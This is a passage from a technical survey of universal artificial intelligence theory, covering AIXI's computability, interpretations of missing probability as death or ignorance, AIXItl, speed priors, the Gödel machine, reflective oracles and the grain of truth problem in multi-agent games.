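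Whether exact recursive AIXI is limit computable could depend on how often its actions are exactly tied. If ties occurred after only finitely many histories, a program could store the right choices for those histories in a table, which would make the agent limit computable. For the iterative agent, Leike and Hutter leave open whether any universal mixture produces infinitely many ties and whether any produces only finitely many.

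### Missing probability as death

The two definitions of value differ only because some probability is missing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. An agent that receives no percept has no new history to act on, so its interaction with the environment ends.

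The recursive value provably treats silence, the agent's death, exactly like entering a state that the agent can't leave and where every reward is 0. The environment doesn't need to contain such a state, because the value counts only the rewards that arrive. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is therefore the worst possible outcome.

Shifting the rewards reverses this. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.6 forever and another leads to immediate silence. The values are 0.6 and 0, so an agent that knows the environment stays alive. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the values become −0.4 and 0, and the same agent chooses to die. In an environment that never ends, subtracting 1 from every reward would not change the agent's choice. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety mechanism, so that an agent would shut itself down once it was able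 to, though they warn that a suicidal agent would pose other dangers.

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to learn the risk of death from experience. Suppose the true environment carries a 10% risk of death at every step, and AIXI gives it the same starting weight as a safe environment that produces the same percepts. Each step that AIXI survives multiplies the weight of the risky environment relative to the safe one by 0.9. After 50 steps the ratio is about 1 to 194, although the next step is as dangerous as the first. Only its death could be evidence for the risky environment, and AIXI learns nothing after it dies. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk from its own course of action goes to zero, whether or not the environment is safe.

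AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. In an environment where one action is safe and the other is a jump off a cliff, AIXI never jumps. Everything it observes therefore has the same probability in this environment as in a copy where the jump is safe. The relative weight of the two environments never changes, so AIXI never becomes sure that it would survive the jump.

If no reward is negative, the death interpretation gives the recursive value, with the same level of computability. With negative rewards, a longer future can lower the total, so the value is no longer lower semicomputable in general.

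### Missing probability as ignorance

A program that stops printing may have stopped making predictions rather than predicted the agent's death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth writes that the death interpretation has not been sufficiently justified. Wyeth and Hutter's alternative is to treat the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next.

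In the earlier toy example, where program B stopped producing output after the string 01, the next bit had probability 1/3 of being a 1 and probability 0 of being a 0, leaving 2/3 unassigned. Under the ignorance interpretation, the true probability of a 1 may be anything from 1/3 to 1. The set of all ordinary probability distributions consistent with a semimeasure in this way is a credal set.

An agent with a credal set needs a rule for making decisions. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a form of averaging that also works when probabilities don't add up. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

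integral over all b ≥ 0 of ν(u ≥ b)

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability the semimeasure gives to a utility of at least b. Suppose a 1 is worth 1 and a 0 is worth 0.4. The utility is sure to be at least 0.4, which contributes 0.4. It exceeds 0.4 with probability 1/3, which contributes a third of the remaining 0.6, or 0.2. The total is 0.6. This is also the lowest expected utility in the credal set, which results from assigning all the missing probability to the 0. The rule is thus to maximise the worst-case expectation. On the death interpretation, the missing part would be worth nothing and the total would be 1/3.

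If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations give the same value, because the worst possible future, a reward of 0 forever, has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter therefore recover the recursive value as a special case of the Choquet integral.

If the lowest reward is above 0, the choice of interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. Step t has weight 2^(−t), so always taking action 1 has a value of 1. If ending means death, always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3, so the agent should take action 1. If ending means ignorance, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every step from then on. This adds another 2/3, for a total of 4/3, which makes action 2 better.

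The ignorance interpretation also removes the odd effect of shifting rewards. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the worst case and every other outcome by the same amount, so the agent ranks its options as before and doesn't start to seek silence.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value is lower semicomputable for a wide class of utilities. The utility must be non-negative, lower semicomputable and continuous, which roughly means that the distant future can't matter much. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if an undiscounted agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, waiting one more step always earns more.

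This is a better class than the limit computability that Leike and Hutter established for the recursive value, but it doesn't directly make the agent easier to compute, because their ε-optimal policy needs only limit-computable values. Updating on a history also involves dividing by its probability, which often destroys lower semicomputability. Ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism either, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge. An ignorant agent could just as well assume the best, or rescale its predictions as Solomonoff did.

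### A limit-computable agent that explores enough

A limit-computable version of AIXI still explores too little, as AIXI does. BayesExp explores enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal, but it relies on exactly optimal policies for both gaining information and earning reward. Its best known upper bound is Δ₃, and Leike and Hutter expect that BayesExp isn't limit computable.

They therefore replace both policies with approximations. When the expected information gain at step t exceeds BayesExp's threshold, εₜ, the modified agent explores with a policy whose expected information gain is within εₜ/2 of the maximum. Otherwise, it takes one step with a policy whose expected reward is within 2^(−t) of the maximum. The resulting agent is limit computable and weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance.

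The threshold εₜ has to fall to zero, but slowly enough that the horizon divided by t · εₜ also goes to zero. The share of time the agent spends exploring then goes to zero. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, a threshold of 1/√t falls slowly enough. The horizon is 688 steps at step one million, where the ratio is about 0.7, and 1,146 steps at step ten billion, where it is about 0.01.

Missing probability can mislead agents that seek information, so Leike and Hutter rescale the mixture before measuring information. In their example, an entropy-seeking agent is in one of two equally likely environments. Action α produces a percept with probability 0.1, and this percept shows which environment the agent is in. Action β produces the same percept in both environments with probability 0.5. Without rescaling, the entropy formula gives 0.43 bits for α and 0.5 bits for β, so the agent prefers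 β even though it can't learn anything from it. With rescaling, α gives 1 bit and β gives none.

For finite horizons, both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent provably have limit-computable ε-optimal versions. The upper bound rises by one level when the horizon is infinite, where looking further ahead may raise or lower the expected gain.

### Why limit computability isn't enough to run an agent

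Every limit-computable function has an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any time for a provisional answer. The answer comes with no indication of its error, so someone who runs such an algorithm for a year still can't tell whether its current recommendation is final. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) distinguishes limit-computable functions from "estimable" ones, for which a program can reach any precision chosen in advance.

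*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that no single program can compute, for every limit computation, a stage after which the answer will not change. If such a program existed, one could apply it to the computation that answers "no" until a given program halts and "yes" from then on. The answer at the computed stage would show whether the given program ever halts, which would solve the halting problem.

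On the reference machine where an agent with a margin of 1/9 acts as a halting oracle, no computable function of the history bounds how long the agent must compute before its choice settles. Even a crude search is infeasible, since running every 100-bit string as a program for one step would take about 10³⁰ steps.

A real agent also has to act before its calculation has settled. Suppose it runs the limit-computing program for t² stages before acting at step t. Its policy is then computable, since another program could repeat those stages and get the same action. If the policy is also deterministic, Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that the agent isn't weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Running 2^t stages, or any other computable number, doesn't help, because an environment can run them too.

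The guarantee for the limit-computable agent therefore holds only for the policy that its calculations converge to, not for any agent that stops them on a computable schedule. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* notes that a randomised anytime algorithm exists for reflective AIXI, a variant for worlds that contain other such agents, and the same caution applies to it. An agent that must act on time needs a weaker goal, such as doing at least as well as every program within fixed limits on length and running time.

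## Theoretical constructions that run in finite time

Hutter already aimed at that weaker goal in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the 2000 paper that introduced AIXI. The idea was to run every program of at most l bits for at most t steps per cycle, where a cycle is one action and one percept, and to use the best output. The resulting agent is called AIXItl.

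AIXItl applies its limits on time and program length to agents. Hutter rejects the more obvious design, which would keep AIXI as it is and restrict the mixture to environments within the same limits, because the agent would still need a full expectimax search. In chess, that agent would outperform any player that searches by brute force within the time limit, but such players are very poor. Under AIXItl, an l-bit program can instead choose its moves by any method that fits within the time limit.

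### How AIXItl chooses an action

Each candidate program reads the history and outputs an action and a rating, which is an estimate of the reward the program will go on to earn. AIXItl takes the action with the highest rating. Without a further condition, a trivial program that always output a rating of one billion would control the agent. Hutter admits a program only if there is a proof that, after every possible history, its rating is no higher than its expected reward under the universal mixture. Such a program is a "valid approximation". The procedure is as follows:

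1. Generate every string of l_P bits and check whether it is a proof, in a chosen formal system, that some program is a valid approximation. Keep the programs that pass.
2. Discard those longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history for at most t steps. If it doesn't finish, set its rating to 0 and its action to anything.
4. Take the action with the highest rating, receive the percept and go back to step 3.

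Steps 1 and 2 happen only once, before the agent first acts.

A candidate program can justify its rating by finding environment programs that fit the history. Its expected reward is a sum over all such programs, each contributing its weight times the reward the candidate would earn there. Since no term is negative, the sum of any subset is a lower bound. For example, a candidate might find a 20-bit environment program that reproduces the history and in which its own plan earns 50. It can then output a rating of 50 · 2^(−20), or about 0.00005. (The rating is small because, as in the AIXI equation, Hutter doesn't divide by the total weight of the programs that fit.) A candidate that adds up only terms it has checked is easy to prove valid. With enough time, ratings of this kind come arbitrarily close to the best possible value.

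### What the theorem guarantees

Let p be any program that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle, and can be proved to be a valid approximation in at most l_P bits. Hutter's theorem states that AIXItl's rating is at least as high as p's in every cycle, whatever the history. This follows from the procedure, because p is one of the programs that AIXItl runs.

The theorem compares ratings, which may be far below the rewards they estimate. If one program would earn 0.9 but can justify a rating of only 0.5, and another would earn 0.6 and is rated 0.6, AIXItl follows the second and earns 0.3 less than it would have with the first.

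The requirement that validity be provable excludes many programs. Some valid programs have no proof of validity, or only proofs longer than l_P bits. Others may choose excellent actions but be unable to derive a bound on their reward in time. A strong chess program with this limitation could output a rating of 0, which is always valid, but any program with a positive rating would then take precedence. Hutter doubts that good decisions at a high level of complexity ever come without some justification, but concedes that the justification may not translate into an estimate of reward. Switching between programs is also a problem, because AIXItl may follow a different one in each cycle, and a program that takes over in the middle of a chess game has to continue a strategy that another program began.

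AIXItl is a computable deterministic policy, so by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem some computable environment can predict and defeat it. But that environment has to do all of AIXItl's calculations itself.

### The cost of running every program

The time per cycle is of order t · 2^l. With l = 100 bits, AIXItl runs up to 2¹⁰⁰ programs, or about 1.3 · 10³⁰, for every action. If t is a billion steps and the computer performs 10¹⁸ steps per second, one action takes about 40 trillion years. A 100-bit program is only as long as about 12 characters of text. Raising the limit to one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, would mean about 10²⁴⁰⁸ programs.

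The setup is even slower, at l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps. A proof about a program has to include the program, so l_P is normally much larger than l. Even if l_P is only 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ strings to check. Hutter notes that this one-time setup takes longer than all the cycles in any reasonable lifetime combined, and expects that removing the factor 2^l without losing universality would be very difficult.

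*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) drops AIXItl's limits on program length and running time by using programming languages in which every program terminates, such as typed lambda calculi. This covers a wider class of environments, but the programs may still take impractically long to run.

### Priors that penalise running time

One can also make prediction computable by giving slow hypotheses less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and developed it in a 2002 paper. He postulated that the total prior probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t.

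His speed prior comes from running random programs with a random budget of steps. The procedure tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes i tosses, the budget is 2^i steps. The remaining budget halves each time the program reads another bit of its own code. A program of L bits that needs T steps therefore requires a budget of about 2^L · T, which has a probability of about 2^(−L)/T. The program's L bits come up with probability 2^(−L), so its weight is about 2^(−2L)/T.

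Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant that counts the length only once. Under this prior, doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. The choice can reverse the order of two programs that fit the same data:

| Prior | Weight | Program A: 10 bits, 2²⁰ steps | Program B: 20 bits, 2⁶ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2^(−L) | 2^(−10) | 2^(−20) |
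| Schmidhuber | 2^(−2L)/T | 2^(−40) | 2^(−46) |
| Filan and colleagues | 2^(−L)/T | 2^(−30) | 2^(−26) |

Under Solomonoff's prior, two deterministic programs that keep fitting the data keep the same relative weight, while a speed prior shifts weight toward the faster one. If one program takes n² steps to print n symbols and another is 20 bits longer but takes n steps, then under Filan and colleagues' prior the longer program outweighs the shorter one after 2²⁰ (about a million) symbols.

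### Which error bounds survive

For sequences that a program can print quickly, Filan and colleagues' prior gives a limit on mistakes only slightly higher than Solomonoff's. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the first n symbols in n² steps. The prior gives those symbols a probability of at least 2^(−1000)/n², and each mistake at least halves the probability of the sequence so far. The predictor therefore makes at most 1,039 mistakes in the first million symbols, compared with at most 1,000 for Solomonoff's predictor. Schmidhuber's prior counts the program's length twice, so its limit is roughly 2,040.

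Only Filan and colleagues' prior has a useful bound for random processes. The bound covers every process whose probabilities a program can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time, that is, in at most some fixed power of n steps. Hutter's bound for Solomonoff's predictor carries over to these processes, except that the limit on total error grows like log n instead of staying constant.

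The same proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior because random outcomes also count as program bits. Counting them twice squares the probability of n fair coin flips, from 2^(−n) to 2^(−2n), and the resulting bound grows in proportion to n. Filan and colleagues suspect that no good bound exists, but the question is open.

### How long a prediction takes

The prior with the better error bounds takes longer to compute, at least with the known algorithms:

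| Time to approximate the prior | Schmidhuber | Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| For any string of n symbols | exponential in n | doubly exponential in n |
| Along a sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |

Both algorithms work in phases. Phase i runs each program of length L ≤ i bits for up to 2^(i−L) steps. After k phases, the programs not yet counted can add at most 2^(−k) to Schmidhuber's prior. For the other prior, which penalises length less, the proof guarantees only that they add at most 2/(k + 1). Reducing the bound to one in a million takes 20 phases for Schmidhuber's prior, or about 40 million steps. For the other prior it takes about two million phases, each more than twice as long as the one before.

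Even the polynomial entry in the table omits an enormous constant factor. If the shortest fast program for a sequence has 100 bits, the bound on the number of steps includes a factor of 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time for all strings. If either were, a fast program could print a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, the same contradiction that rules out a computable M. A designer can avoid this by limiting in advance which processes the predictor can learn. Filan and colleagues cite a 1989 construction by Vovk that runs in polynomial time but learns only processes within a fixed running time and description length.

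### If the world is slow to compute

Suppose the true program has 100 bits but needs 2^n steps to print n symbols. Under Filan and colleagues' prior its weight is 2^(−100−n), which limits the number of mistakes to 100 + n. This bound is useless because there are only n symbols to predict. A 10-bit instruction to copy random coin flips gives the same string a probability of about 2^(−10−n)/n, which is higher until n reaches about 2⁹⁰. The prior therefore does little to favor the true program over pure noise, although a faster program that approximates the true one could still improve the predictions. Hutter gives opponents in strategic games and the chemistry of biomolecules as examples of environments that may be hard to calculate.

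Schmidhuber defends the assumption that our own world can be computed quickly, and infers that apparently random events, such as the timing of a neutron's decay, follow from a short and fast program. He acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence for this yet, and suggests that nobody has looked systematically. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) calls the speed prior the most conservative of the priors it compares, because this prior gives almost no probability to finding a better compression of the data than the best one so far.

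### Why cleverer search may not help

Cryptography gives a reason to expect that no method, even one that doesn't try programs blindly, avoids exponential running time in general. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert, and much of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) recounts a 1990 result by Impagliazzo and Levin that one-way functions exist exactly when universal extrapolation is infeasible. Universal extrapolation means taking the start of the output of any fast random process and sampling a continuation with the right probabilities.

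*The program is still there* (2026) applies this to searching for programs. If one-way functions exist, then for large N there are strings of N bits that can each be produced by a fast program of about √N bits, yet no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a program of N/2 bits. For a string of a million bits, this would mean that a program of about 1,000 bits exists, but the search can't find even one of 500,000 bits.

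In the other direction, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that an efficient way to estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity would also make Solomonoff-style prediction efficient. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) draws approximate samples from a time-bounded universal distribution instead of calculating its probabilities. The hardness results apply to specially constructed strings, so they don't establish how hard a typical agent's data are.

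### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) objects that AIXItl can never reduce its own huge constants because its proof search is fixed. The Gödel machine can rewrite any of its software, including its proof searcher.

The Gödel machine starts with an ordinary policy for acting and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the designer's assumptions about the environment, and a utility function such as expected total reward. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher utility than keeping the current software. When it finds both, the machine switches.

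The utility accounts for the time spent searching. In Schmidhuber's example, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The machine only has to prove that leaving now is better than planning further, and it can work out the route on the way.

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, every such switch has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. This is because keeping the current software includes continuing the search and making any later switch, so the machine has already compared the new program with all of those possibilities. But the utilities depend on the axioms, so if the axioms describe the environment wrongly, a provably good rewrite may do harm.

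| | AIXItl | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|
| Search | All proofs up to l_P bits, once; then all admitted programs, every cycle | Pairs of a rewrite and a proof, throughout its life |
| What it has to prove | A program's rating never exceeds its expected reward | Switching now has higher utility than not switching |
| Guarantee | A rating at least as high as that of any provably valid program within the limits | Each switch is better than waiting for another |

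Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions, the Gödel machine keeps its initial policy, however poor, because no theorem justifying a switch can be proved. The first search is also slow, because the searcher divides its time among proof-generating programs according to their length, and a 100-bit program gets about 2^(−100) of the total. Later searches may be faster if the machine finds a better searcher.

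AIXItl can also serve as the initial policy. If pressing a lever gives reward, a short proof may show that interrupting AIXItl's setup to start pressing is better than letting it continue.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no test that always terminates can accept every improvement and reject everything else. They construct a program that runs the test on its own code, then prints 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it. Printing 1 counts as an improvement and printing 0 does not, so the test is wrong either way. The Gödel machine is consistent with this result because it may search forever and may miss real improvements. The paper also shows that such a test is possible for a finite list of proposals if improvement is measured by a score that takes limited time to compute. However, it constructs a series of updates that each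 raise this score and lower the true one.

Recent systems named after the Gödel machine replace its proofs with tests. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as rewriting the code of coding agents and evaluating the results on benchmarks, while the underlying language models stay fixed. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, require statistical evidence of improvement, which limits the risk of harmful changes but again doesn't guarantee that the system finds any good ones. Schmidhuber's theorem accounts for how a rewrite affects all later rewrites, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between coding agents' scores and their potential for further self-improvement.

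### What a designer can learn from these proofs

AIXItl shows that, in principle, if some program within the limits can solve a task and justify its ratings, a fixed algorithm can match those ratings without anyone knowing the program in advance. Hutter concludes that what remains of the AI problem is computational. But the theorem doesn't establish whether a good program exists at 100 bits or only at a billion, and AIXItl's code gives no information about what that program would look like.

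The code can be short because its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits, but this doesn't show that intelligence has a simple design. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed that a computable predictor that learns every sequence up to a given complexity must have roughly that complexity. AIXItl is not a counterexample because its guarantee holds only up to the time limit t. Hutter also thinks evolution may have stored information in our genes that no short algorithm could rediscover in a reasonable time.

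Such proofs also don't help a designer choose between algorithms. An algorithm that takes 2¹⁰⁰ · n steps is asymptotically faster than one that takes n³, but it takes fewer steps only when n exceeds 2⁵⁰, at which point both take about 10⁴⁵ steps. The designer should therefore pick the n³ algorithm for any problem a computer could finish. Hutter suggests making AIXI practical with narrower mixtures, special-purpose methods and more selective searches for programs. A search that skips some programs can miss the best one, so each such shortcut needs its own proof or experimental test.

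## Agents that must predict other agents as powerful as themselves

AIXI's mixture covers every environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below. AIXI itself is harder to compute than these environments, so a world that contains a second AIXI, or the computer that runs the first one, has no weight in the mixture. The theorems on prediction error and on-policy values require the true environment to have positive weight, so they don't apply to such a world. AIXI might still do well there, but no theorem guarantees that two AIXIs playing a game would learn to predict each other.

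Adding the missing policy to the class doesn't solve this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives an example with two players. If player 2 adds player 1's policy to its hypotheses, its predictions change, and its own best policy may change too. Player 1 then has to add that new policy, which may change player 1's best policy, and so on. To avoid this, the class would have to contain, from the start, the best policies of agents that reason over that same class.

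### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this difficulty for players who repeat a known game forever and see each other's actions. A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the policies that the others follow. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player is Bayes-optimal and has a grain of truth, play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. A Nash equilibrium is the case where ε is zero.

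The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies for which this condition holds. A small class that works comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoff in each round.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3/4 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 1/4 |

Let the class consist of "trigger" policies. Each cooperates until a fixed step or until the other player defects, then defects forever. The one exception has no fixed step and cooperates for as long as the other player does.

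Suppose a player knows that the other will start to defect at step 10. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.9, its best reply is to start defecting at step 9, which is also a trigger policy. If the other is likely to go on cooperating, the best reply is to cooperate too, since permanent cooperation is worth 0.75 and defecting now is worth 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.25 = 0.325. A player's best policy belongs to the class whatever its prior over the class. Two such players therefore end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

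If we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action, the class no longer always contains a best reply. After a round of mutual defection, a player who believes it faces tit-for-tat should cooperate. This earns 0 in the next round and 3/4 in every later one, for a value of 0.675, while continued defection is worth 0.25. But no policy in the class does this, because trigger policies never return to cooperation and tit-for-tat returns only after the other player cooperates.

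The class of all computable policies fails similarly, because the Bayes-optimal policies over it aren't computable. The class of all policies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member positive weight.

### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

Two players who try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because each simulation contains another. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the reflective oracle to avoid this problem. A program can query the oracle about how another program will behave, without running that program.

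Each query consists of a program T, an input and a number p. T may flip coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if T outputs 1 on that input with probability above p, and "no" if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The random answers matter for programs that set out to contradict the oracle. Consider a program that asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies:

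1. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program always outputs 0. Its probability of outputting 1 is then 0, so "yes" was wrong.
2. If the oracle always answers "no", the program always outputs 1, so "no" was wrong.
3. If the oracle answers "yes" with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. Unless this is exactly 1/2, the rules require a definite answer, which leads back to one of the first two cases.
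4. If q = 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2. That is exactly the threshold, where the oracle is free to randomise, so everything is consistent.

With a threshold of 0.7 in place of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "yes" 30% of the time.

The oracle also handles programs that may run forever without producing an output. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle treats it as outputting 1 with some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5. Another program can find this probability to within a thousandth by binary search, using ten queries. All programs that use the oracle get the same probability, so they agree on how to fill in the missing output.

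This freedom keeps the oracle weaker than a halting oracle. For example, a program might run some calculation and output 1 if the calculation halts. The oracle must answer that the program outputs 1 if the calculation halts, but it may give the same answer if the calculation never halts, so that answer doesn't settle which is the case.

The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein gave a construction in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their algorithm lists all queries and, at stage k, looks for approximate answers to the first k of them. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and rejects any set of answers that the runs contradict. If no acceptable extension remains, it backtracks. There are only finitely many options at each stage, so the algorithm revises each stage only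 finitely often. Its answers therefore converge to a reflective oracle, which makes that oracle limit computable.

### A class that contains its own best replies

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein fix one reflective oracle and consider the class of all policies that programs with access to it can carry out. This class includes every computable policy. It also includes the Bayes-optimal policies for every lower semicomputable prior over the class, which is what the grain of truth problem requires.

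A best reply stays inside the class because the oracle can compare the values of actions. If actions α and β have values of 0.7 and 0.6, the agent can ask the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.55. The oracle answers that this probability is above 1/2, so the agent takes α. Exact ties make ordinary AIXI harder to compute, but here a tie puts the probability at exactly 1/2, and the agent can follow whichever answer the oracle gives because both actions are equally good.

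The same construction works for environments, and an agent that plans with a mixture over them is called reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. The enlarged class is not much harder to compute than the old one, since with a suitable oracle every environment in it is still limit computable.

Nine years later, Leike and Taylor returned to the problem with Cole Wyeth and Hutter in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They write that the 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and neither fully stated nor proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, where the game is known. To solve it, they construct a policy inside the class that gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other policy in the class gives it. A player can use this policy as its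 model of an unknown opponent. They then prove that Bayes-optimal players with such models come to play like an ε-Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game. The players don't have to know that their opponents are Bayesian, which Leike and Taylor had thought necessary in the earlier paper.

### Random play without a taste for randomness

The result for known games is surprising in matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium of a single round, both choose each side with probability one half, because either would exploit any pattern in the other's play. But a Bayes-optimal player never needs to randomise, since some definite action is always at least as good as a coin flip. Earlier work had used this conflict to prove that no reasonable class could work.

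John Nachbar's impossibility theorem assumes, among other things, that for every random policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the random one gives more than a certain probability. The reflective class violates this assumption because it contains a contrary policy, which at step t queries the oracle about what the t-th program on a list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on that list, so at some step it takes an action that the contrary policy never would.

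In a different argument, Dean Foster and Peyton Young add a small random number, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff. Two actions then almost never have exactly equal values, so rational players almost never randomise. Either they fail to predict each other or one of them misses a chance to exploit the other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also determines how to complete programs that stop producing output, and this can shift the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

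This reply answers Foster and Young within the theory, but it also shows how much the theorem relies on the oracle. Equilibrium in matching pennies depends on exact ties, which come from the way the idealised oracle fills in probabilities that no program supplies.

### Games with unknown rules

If the players don't know the game either, a grain of truth is no longer enough for Bayes-optimal agents, because a dogmatic prior can still stop them from exploring. Both papers therefore use Thompson sampling, which is asymptotically optimal in mean over any countable class of environments.

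Each player treats the rest of the world, including the other players, as a single environment. It need not know at the start that other players exist. If all the players are Thompson samplers over the reflective class, each faces an environment in that class, so the theorem for single agents applies to every player. Therefore, for any ε, the probability that a player's policy is within ε of the best reply to the others approaches 1. This holds in every computable game, whether or not the game repeats. The policies are limit computable.

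The result assumes that the prior weights add up to exactly 1 and that a program with access to the oracle can calculate them to any chosen precision. Solomonoff's weights may add up to less, in which case the sampler sometimes fails to draw an environment and its behaviour is undefined. The theorem for unknown games therefore does not cover the standard universal prior, although the theorem for known games does.

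The other condition is that "best reply", like asymptotic optimality, ignores the reward an agent has already lost by exploring. An equilibrium also need not be a good outcome, since permanent defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Predicting actions together with percepts

Reflective AIXI can model other agents, but it still treats its own policy as outside the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter compare ordinary AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to alter the player. Researchers often assert that AIXI therefore fails as a model of an agent that runs on a physical computer, and Wyeth and Hutter try to determine which failures can be proved.

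The most direct fix, called joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history of actions and percepts, as if one program had produced both. The agent then plans using the resulting predictions of its percepts.

Under this scheme, an action counts as evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. In one, the agent presses a button with probability 0.9 and a light is green. In the other, it presses with probability 0.1 and the light is red. The button doesn't affect the light. After pressing the button, joint AIXI gives green a probability of 0.9. Ordinary AIXI learns nothing from its own choice, so it stays at 0.5. If green brings a reward, joint AIXI presses the button because pressing is evidence that the light is green. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, in contrast to causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects.

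Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment, where each percept is a copy of the action just taken. For some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never converges to this rule, and the probability it assigns to the percepts so far goes to zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture can't fail in this way. If the copying rule has a 10-bit program, the probability of the percepts never falls below 2^(−10), whatever the actions. Joint AIXI has no such lower bound because its mixture must also predict the actions, and the sequence that causes the failure is uncomputable.

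An adversary picks the actions in this proof, and joint AIXI's own policy may never produce anything like them. Rescaling the predictions as Solomonoff did lets the mixture learn every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that takes its hypotheses from joint AIXI but updates their weights using only percepts. It always gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ordinary AIXI's mixture gives them, so it can learn the copying rule.

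None of these theorems deals with damage to the agent's hardware. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more radical model, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. The environment can overwrite the agent at any time. Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures every problem of this kind, but doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

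### Cooperation between similar agents

Like ordinary AIXI, joint AIXI has the defect that its own behaviour lies outside its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues including Hutter, combines joint prediction with a hypothesis class that does contain the agent. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a rule that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. If the true universe has positive weight, the agent's predictions of its actions and percepts converge to the truth.

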